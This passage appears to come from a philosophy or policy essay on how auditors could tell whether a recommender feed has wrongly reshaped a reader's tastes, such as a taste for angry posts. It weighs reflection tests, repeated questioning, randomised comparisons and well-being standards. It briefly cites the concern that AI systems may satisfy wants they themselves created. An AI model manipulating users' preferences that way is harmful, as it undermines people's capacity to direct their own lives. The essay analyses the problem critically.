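*Taking psychology seriously* argues that people need "agentic capabilities" as well as opportunities. In *Individual Agency in Behavioral Public Policy*, Dold gives policy analysts another reason to look at capacities. Preferences adapt to circumstances, and people often form them while choosing, so outsiders struggle to tell which are "true". Some researchers have therefore turned to interventions that strengthen people's agency, such as training in decision-making.

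Dold and Schubert (2018) give this approach a basis in a theory of the self. They define the self by its capacity to learn and reflect on new preferences, and reject the picture of a person as two selves, one of which holds the real preferences. On this view, a user's taste for angry posts can be her own even if it is new. An auditor should ask whether she can still reflect on it and change it, rather than whether she has changed it.

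An auditor could test this by giving the reader a reason to use the calm feed. Suppose a river is about to flood her town, and only that feed carries the official warnings. If she switches for the evening, she can still recognise a reason against her usual choice and act on it. She may go back to the angry feed the next day without losing that capacity.

Suppose instead that an old friend tells her she has become bad company since she started reading angry posts. In week one she would have considered this a good reason to switch, but in week ten she thinks her friend is naive about politics. She may have become less able to recognise reasons, or she may have changed her mind about whether this is one. To tell which, the auditor needs a list of the reasons she ought to recognise. The feed may have shaped that list if it comes from what she now thinks, and if it comes from someone else, the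 auditor is judging the content of her values.

Judging the capacity does work for skills with their own standards of success. An auditor can test whether months on a feed have made people worse at following a long argument or spotting a false claim, and the result won't depend on whether those people like angry posts. This covers many of the weakened abilities that worry Graff. It doesn't help with the reader if she reasons as well as ever and has only acquired a new taste.

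### Asking earlier, or asking other people

The platform could ask the reader before it changes her, which is more honest than asking only afterwards. In week one it might explain that readers of this feed usually come to value angry posts twice as highly, and ask whether she wants that. If she refuses, her contentment in week ten would not count as permission.

Her first answer still doesn't automatically count for more than her last one, as the poet and the listener with the quartets both show. The question can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the figures were equivalent. Brown describes a woman who went into law to please her parents. Her wish to be a painter takes shape only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself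 as a lawyer. The question helps her know herself, but it also changes what she wants.

People's answers vary even when no recommender is influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random. The study gives a reason not to treat one early answer as a person's settled view, although choosing between patients is not much like choosing a feed.

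Asking more than once would help. If a user has an independent 15 percent chance of giving an untypical answer each time, the majority of three answers will be untypical only about 6 percent of the time. This removes much of the noise but can't show whether a real change of mind is an improvement. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier view, her later one or neither.

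A randomised comparison doesn't rely on any individual's memory or consistency. Suppose a platform randomly assigns 100 people to an angry feed and 100 to a calm one, and in week ten offers everyone the same switch between the two. Of those who had the angry feed, 90 choose it, compared with 20 of those who had the calm one. If having the angry feed made nobody less inclined to choose it, it caused about 70 of the 90 choices.

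This is the best evidence available on how many choices the feed produced. It doesn't identify which 70 people would otherwise have chosen differently. It also doesn't show that anything is wrong, because a feed that recommended string quartets for ten weeks could produce the same two numbers. A company that published them would tell the public a lot about its power over users, but the public would still have to decide which uses of that power to accept.

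### Reflection away from the feed

Christman's test is whether a person would disown a desire if she knew how it arose. An auditor could try to keep the feed from influencing her answer. The user might spend a month off the app, see a dated record of what it showed her and which of her requests it ignored, and discuss the record with people who had never used the app. She would then say whether she wanted to keep her taste for angry posts.

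This is a much better test than the switch in week ten, but the person reflecting would still have spent ten weeks on the feed. A month away may not restore her old values. Using only values the feed had never influenced would mean consulting the person she would have been without it. The nearest available evidence is a control group, whose members may judge her taste by values she has good reason to reject.

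Christman could fairly reply that this asks for too much. His account allows reflection to be influenced, as long as it isn't distorted. Everyone reflects with values that came from somewhere, so influence alone can't disqualify a judgement. But the auditor then has to distinguish distortion from ordinary influence. Dworkin gave no full rule for doing that, and ten weeks of posts that the reader chose to open would be a hard case.

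A reader's reflection can still provide evidence against a feed, even if it can't show that the feed is harmless. If she disowns her taste after a fair account of its history, she does so despite ten weeks of influence in the other direction, which is strong evidence that something went wrong, provided the auditor's description didn't push her towards that answer. If she endorses her taste, that is weaker evidence in the feed's favour, because the feed could have produced the endorsement too. The same applies to the switch, because a reader's decision to leave in week ten is stronger evidence about the feed than a decision to stay.

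### Reasons that do not depend on desires

Another reply defines reasons so that the reader's present desires don't determine them. If chronic anger is bad for her, for example, the feed can't remove that reason to leave by changing her tastes. This reply escapes the endogeneity problem by adopting a substantive standard, which proceduralists had hoped to avoid.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes a standard of this type for an economy where AI can do much of the cognitive work. Ruan observes that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped create, and would judge them by their contribution to people's lasting capabilities to flourish. An auditor who applied this to the reader would look at things like her health, relationships and ability to direct her own life. But someone has to choose which of these count and how much of each is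 enough. Ruan leaves such choices to a legitimate decision procedure rather than a universal formula.

A designer could try correcting only mistakes of fact or logic. Sugden discusses such an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. In one of Bernheim's examples, a woman named Norma picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have chosen the red box of apples. Bernheim and Rangel would discount her choice and conclude that the red box is better for her, without judging her taste in fruit.

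This works for users whom a false explanation has misled, but it doesn't help with the two feeds. The reader would choose the calm feed in week one and the angry feed in week ten, and she could understand both options perfectly each time. When two sound choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel rule out only conclusions that fit none of the evidence, so both feeds remain acceptable. The philosopher Johanna Thoma's version, which Sugden also discusses, asks what a person would prefer if she reasoned ideally from her current interests, but by week ten the reader's interests already include the taste for anger.

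To decide between the feeds, an auditor therefore needs some view about what is good for the reader, though not a complete theory of the good life. The European Commission's cases against addictive design rely on health and well-being, and most people would accept sleep as part of those. If the angry feed makes its readers lose an hour of sleep a night, a regulator can object to it without judging the value of anger.

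If the readers sleep well, keep their friends and understand exactly what they are reading, that objection no longer applies. The regulator would then have to leave the feed alone or claim that a taste for anger is bad in itself. Some people would gladly make that claim, but it would contradict the considered view of the readers they wanted to protect.
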